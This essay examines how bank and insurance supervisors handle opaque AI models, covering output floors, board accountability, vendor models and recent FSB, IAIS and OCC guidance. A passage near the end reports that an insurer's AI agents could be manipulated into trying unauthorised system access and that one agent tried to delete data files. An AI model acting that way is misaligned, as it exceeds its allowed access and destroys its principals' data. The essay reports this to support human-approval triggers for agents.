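Capital models need extra care because banks benefit from a low result. Alonso and Carbó compared models using a major Spanish bank's data in *Understanding the performance of machine learning models to predict credit default*. Schwartz and colleagues cite Alonso and Carbó's research as evidence that capital requirements could fall by 12.4% to 17%. Some of that reduction may reflect better measurement of risk, but good performance on one measure doesn't guarantee a safe capital figure. In the Baesens study, TabPFN-3 ranked borrowers best but predicted too few defaults in all 14 data sets, by an average of 1.42 percentage points, while logistic regression was almost exactly right on average. Banks normally adjust the overall level of predicted defaults in a separate step, which could correct the problem, but the supervisor would need to check that they had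 done so.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call the use of complex AI in capital calculations "trickier" than other uses. Supervisors could refuse to allow it, but then banks would have less reason to develop it for managing risk. At least one bank, Intesa Sanpaolo, has already used machine learning to calculate capital for credit risk. As a compromise, they suggest allowing well-performing models to a limited degree.

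One option is to allow these models only for certain kinds of risk and certain exposures, though the paper doesn't specify which. Credit cards would be a sensible place to start, because a large bank has thousands of defaults a year and can soon tell whether the model is wrong. Big companies default so rarely that loans to them would be a poor choice. Unfortunately, foundation models in the Baesens study outperformed CatBoost by the most when defaults were rare, which is when a bank has the least evidence to check them against.

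The other option is a stricter output floor, which limits how far a model can reduce the bank's risk figure. Suppose the standard method gives a bank risk-weighted assets (its loans, adjusted for how risky they are) of £1,000 million, and its AI model gives £600 million. Under Basel III, the current global standard, the floor is 72.5% of the standard method's result, so the bank must use £725 million and hold 8% of that, £58 million, as capital. The paper doesn't give a percentage for a stricter floor, but an invented figure of 85% would raise the risk-weighted assets to £850 million and the capital to £68 million.

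| Method | Risk-weighted assets (£m) | Capital at 8% (£m) | Saving (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 1,000 | 80 | 0 |
| AI model, no floor | 600 | 48 | 32 |
| AI model, 72.5% floor | 725 | 58 | 22 |
| AI model, 85% floor | 850 | 68 | 12 |

The stricter floor cuts the reward for using the model from £22 million to £12 million. It also protects against error. If the true figure is £800 million, the bank needs £64 million of capital, and only the 85% floor provides it.

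A stricter floor for AI models would encourage banks that use the standard method to adopt AI, but it could discourage the banks with the most experience of internal models, which may already have an approved traditional model. If a bank's traditional model gives £700 million, the ordinary floor raises the figure to £725 million and the bank holds £58 million. Switching to the AI model would increase its requirement to £68 million, even if the AI model is more accurate.

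The example also simplifies the Basel floor, which applies to a bank's total risk-weighted assets and not to each model. Suppose the bank has a second group of loans, for which the standard method gives £1,000 million and a traditional model gives £900 million. The two models together give £1,500 million, which is above the floor of £1,450 million, so the bank gets the full benefit of the AI model's £600 million. Raising the floor for the whole bank to 85% would increase the total to £1,700 million, but it could also penalize banks that use no AI. To restrain only the AI model, the supervisor would need a separate floor for the loans it covers. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues probably intend this, since they propose the stricter floor for the risk weights that such models produce.

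## Holding boards responsible and deciding whether the rules need to change

A circuit breaker or a stricter output floor limits the damage a bad model can do, but people at the bank decide whether to use the model. Supervisors hold the board and senior management ultimately responsible for that decision, even when none of them understands how the model works.

### What directors have to understand

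Pérez-Cruz and colleagues rely on directors' existing duties to oversee model risk management and challenge the models, and propose no new ones. For insurers, they cite the IAIS's view that someone must be clearly accountable for setting expectations about AI systems, so that the output is explainable, fair and unbiased.

A director can meet these duties without understanding a neural network's calculations. The imaginary lender's board could ask how much better the network performs than the best interpretable model, how both performed in a simulated recession, and who has the authority to switch the network off. If the head of lending has no good answers, the directors have reason to reject the network, even if the SHAP charts look convincing.

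Restoy doubts that boards are well equipped for this kind of questioning. In a May 2026 speech in Manila, he said that many authorities have tried to make independent directors more independent by limiting their pay, their years of service and even their access to the bank's staff. As a result, the directors meant to oversee a large, complex bank may depend on other paid work and usually have no support staff of their own there. Most countries also now give more weight to diversity when choosing directors, sometimes putting it ahead of technical knowledge of the business. He cited a survey of research that found no clear link between a board's size, independence or diversity and the bank's performance or its chance of failing. The survey did support the idea that banks do better when directors have expertise in banking and finance.

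The speech does not mention AI, but the problem it describes is probably worse with AI. A part-time director with no staff has to rely on what executives say about a model, and those executives may be the ones who want to use it. Letting directors question the validators in private would help. The research on expertise is less useful here. It covered knowledge of banking and finance, so it doesn't show that a bank needs a data scientist on its board.

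Restoy also described individual accountability regimes, which Britain introduced first, in 2015. Banks must record what each senior official is responsible for, and executives answer for failings in their area unless they took "reasonable steps" to prevent them. This suits opaque models fairly well, because an executive can take reasonable steps without being able to explain every output. The lender's head of credit could show that she commissioned the recession test, acted on the validators' objections and kept the old scorecard ready for use. But she would also have to justify choosing an opaque model, and shouldn't be able to escape blame by saying that nobody could have understood it.

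### Why more capital is not enough

Restoy's interest in how banks are run long predates the AI paper. In the Mexican speech of November 2023, he said that no level of capital could make up for poor governance or an unsustainable business model. That March, Restoy (2023) had made a similar point about technology in *Technology and climate*, arguing that no sensible amount of capital would compensate for a serious disruption to a bank's critical services. In Manila, he added that a fall of only 5% in the value of a bank's assets would wipe out the minimum it must hold in common equity, the capital that absorbs losses first.

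In the lending example, suppose the lender must hold common equity worth 4.5% of its £100 million of loans, or £4.5 million. When defaults rise from 2% to 4%, it loses £1 million more than its interest rates cover. Its capital can absorb that loss, so capital helps with a single mistake. But if the lender keeps making loans on the same forecast and defaults stay at 4%, by the fifth year it has lost £5 million, more than the entire minimum. Real banks hold more than the minimum and have other profits, so they would last longer, but they would still have to correct the model eventually.

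Restoy therefore wants supervisors to press banks to change how they are run, not only to hold more capital. In the Mexican speech he described a scale of measures, from observations and recommendations to specific requirements with penalties for ignoring them. If the lender's directors could not say how their model would behave in a recession, a supervisor could recommend a test, then require one, then penalize the lender for not doing it. In 2023 he and three other outside experts reviewed the European Central Bank's supervision and recommended giving such measures a bigger role.

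He admits that this makes supervision more intrusive. It takes legal powers and more staff, which he said many countries still lacked. Supervisors must also accept some risk of lawsuits and damage to their reputation. He thinks it is incompatible with many agencies' habit of regularly checking a fixed set of indicators.

In Manila, Restoy accepted as fair the criticism that supervisors may use their judgment badly, since they can intervene too much or act only after a bank's finances have deteriorated. He proposed that supervisors write risk appetite frameworks, as banks already do. The authority would first decide how much risk of failing in its own objectives it will tolerate, whether from acting or from not acting. It would then choose indicators for applying that tolerance, and have a team independent of the front-line supervisors check that they apply it consistently.

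Restoy proposed this for supervision in general, but it could also make decisions on explainability waivers more consistent, since two banks with equally opaque models might otherwise get different answers. For example, an authority could decide not to consider a waiver for a lending model if the main reason it gives for refusing a loan stays the same in fewer than 90% of repeated SHAP runs. The independent team would compare decisions across banks. Someone would still have to choose the threshold, but it would be the same for every bank.

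### Models that the bank did not build

Directors have a harder job when the model comes from another company. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, about half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because of third-party models. Two years is a long time in AI, so the survey is better evidence that the problem exists than of its size today. Firms generally have to buy LLMs because they lack the money and computing power to develop their own.

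The bank is still expected to meet the usual requirements, but its supplier may treat the model's design and training as trade secrets. Some countries require firms to have their models validated by independent outsiders, who would be denied the same information.

Suppose the lender buys its credit score from a vendor that won't reveal the formula. The 2011 American guidance suggested benchmarking as well as varying the inputs. The lender could score the same applicants with a simple model of its own and investigate the cases where the two scores differ most. The Japanese principles acknowledge that validation may have to rest on the best information available. The stricter Emirati rule would bar the lender from using the score until it fully understood the model.

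Pérez-Cruz and colleagues don't say which approach they prefer. The Emirati rule gives banks a strong reason to demand information and gives vendors who want to sell in the country a reason to provide it. But even complete disclosure would not let a bank fully understand an LLM. The Japanese concession is realistic, but on its own it puts no pressure on a vendor that discloses very little. The American approach is probably the most useful of the three because it tests how the model treats the bank's own customers, which is what the bank most needs to know.

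Those tests cover only the cases the bank thinks to try and the version of the model it tests. Many guidelines set out what firms should do when a model changes, but as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out, it is unclear what counts as a change in an AI model, and some models update automatically as new data arrive. A sensible contract would require the vendor to announce updates so that the bank can repeat its tests. A bank can also adjust a bought LLM by training it further on relevant data, or by having it answer from a fixed set of documents. Both methods limit what can go wrong, although the bank still can't see from them how the developer built the model.

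No single bank can deal with the danger that many lenders will rely on the same flawed model. If ten lenders buy the same credit-scoring model and it underestimates defaults in a recession, all ten will make too many bad loans at once. Each may have validated the model carefully without knowing that its competitors used it too.

### Adapting the rules or writing new ones

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think the existing guidelines need revising rather than replacing. They want authorities to extend the guidelines beyond capital models to the other models firms use, recognize that many of those models are now AI, and update the guidelines as industry practice develops.

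They don't think the guidelines have to be technology-specific. That makes sense for the basic duties, since a bank should be able to justify refusing a loan whether it used a neural network or a spreadsheet. But some problems are specific to newer models. A bank can compare a default forecast with what borrowers later do, but it may use one LLM for many tasks that have no right answers readily available to check against. If an LLM summarizes a customer's complaint, no later event will show whether the summary was accurate, so somebody has to read both. General principles would need examples or annexes to cover such cases, and authorities could update these more often than the principles.

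Revised guidelines would achieve little if supervisors could not judge what firms send them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call for staff training and warn that this is "no trivial task", because even inherently interpretable models can be hard to understand. Waivers would increase the need for training, because a supervisor would have to notice, for example, that a bank had compared its neural network only with an outdated form of logistic regression.

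Two years earlier, Restoy had sounded much less satisfied with revising existing rules. In the March 2023 speech, he criticized the slogan "same activity, same risk, same regulation" as relatively optimistic and said that technological disruption called for "much more than simply adapting old rules". Restoy (2022) had gone further in *The digital disruption*, calling the regulatory setup "simply not fit for purpose". He wanted rules that covered each large technology company as a whole, because regulating activities one at a time could miss the conflicts and dependencies between them.

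His two examples, decentralized crypto platforms and cloud computing, explain most of the difference. On decentralized crypto platforms, authorities can't easily identify an owner to hold responsible. In cloud computing, banks rent computing power and storage from a few companies, and in the Mexican speech he warned that a long outage at one of the three largest could affect the whole financial system. Outsourcing rules require each bank to manage its supplier, but one bank has little influence over a company that size. He therefore called for authorities to regulate the cloud providers directly, as well as the banks that use them.

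In the same speech, Restoy was more cautious about adding to the rules for banks. He argued that banks were still absorbing the Basel III reforms, that further tightening might restrict their lending too much, and that capital and liquidity requirements were poorly suited to their main weaknesses. He favours new rules for powerful companies that financial regulation doesn't properly cover, but better supervision for banks, which it already covers heavily. The 2025 paper fits the second approach because it concerns how regulated firms use models. It also goes further than extending old rules, because waivers would let supervisors relax a standard that those rules imply.

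AI developers are outside financial regulation, banks can't easily replace them, and one bank has little power to make them disclose anything. Restoy's argument about cloud providers seems to apply to them too, but he has not extended it. His March 2023 speech does not mention AI. In November he called for specific regulation of outside companies that provide critical services to banks. Those could one day include an AI developer, but his example was again the cloud. The 2025 paper leaves the duties with banks and insurers. It comes closest to discussing rules for AI developers in a footnote on the European Union's code of practice for them, which includes a form for documenting their models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say this somewhat eases the lack of information.

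Bank supervisors have decent reasons not to oversee LLM developers. A bank that keeps a simpler model in reserve can stop using an LLM faster than it can move its main systems to another cloud. Developers also sell to hospitals, schools and governments, so a bank supervisor is not the obvious authority to oversee how they train their models. But these reasons weaken as more banks rely on the same few LLMs for critical work. Regulating cloud providers would help if an LLM went offline, but it would not address a flaw in the model that affected every bank using it.

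### How other authorities have responded

The EU has dealt with much of this through general law rather than bank supervision. When Pérez-Cruz and colleagues wrote in September 2025, the EU's AI Act and data protection law already gave people some protection against automated decisions, and the code of practice addressed developers. Canada's revised guideline was then available only as a 2023 draft. That draft was the only document in their review that explicitly expected validators to make sure the relevant people could understand a model.

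The insurance supervisors' 2025 paper is close to Restoy's position. The IAIS applied its existing principles to AI rather than writing new ones. It wants supervisors to require meaningful explanations, especially where AI has a material effect on customers or solvency. Supervisors could also make the use of complex systems conditional on tools such as SHAP, while recognizing the tools' limits. If an insurer still can't achieve the desired level of explainability, the IAIS says the insurer should consider extra safeguards, such as human oversight, and document them. This resembles a waiver, but according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' summary, the insurer doesn't have to show that the complex system performs significantly better, which their own test requires.

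The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, published its own final guidance on 15 October 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the guidance's 12 voluntary practices. The FSB advises firms to understand how their AI systems produce outcomes, favour explainable models where appropriate, and add controls where transparency is limited. It also advises them to manage their dependence on outside AI providers, including the risk that too many firms rely on the same ones. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) presented the July draft as a reference mainly for boards and senior management.

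The FSB gives much more attention than Pérez-Cruz and colleagues to AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. According to DIGIT, a large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to access systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files. An explanation afterwards would be of little use if the files were lost. The FSB wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a human for approval, as reported in The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). It also dropped a draft recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees", on the grounds that agents don't reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. Dropping it was also good for accountability, because a manager who thinks of an agent as a colleague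 may assume it will use common sense.

American supervisors have divided their guidance by technology. Their April 2026 guidance on models left out generative and agentic AI, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has since written a separate framework for its examiners. The framework uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following a presidential order of October 2026. The OCC (2026) tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks don't have to set a risk appetite specifically for it. Controls could instead become stricter as the consequences of failure grow.

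The OCC also suggests rating a system by what it could do wrong, how much authority it has and how closely people watch it, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This approach avoids much of the irony in the existing risk ratings. It also suits agents better, because an agent's permissions may matter more than whether anyone can explain how it works.

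Restoy would probably welcome the reliance on examiners' judgment, but the American agencies seem less inclined to use it forcefully. Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*, reported a July speech in which Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favoured lighter supervision of low-risk uses of AI. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would agree with her on that. Restoy and the agencies are more likely to disagree about a risky model at a badly run bank. The agencies won't criticize a bank solely for departing from their model guidance, whereas Restoy wants supervisors to step in early, when the bank's management is weak but its loans have not yet suffered.
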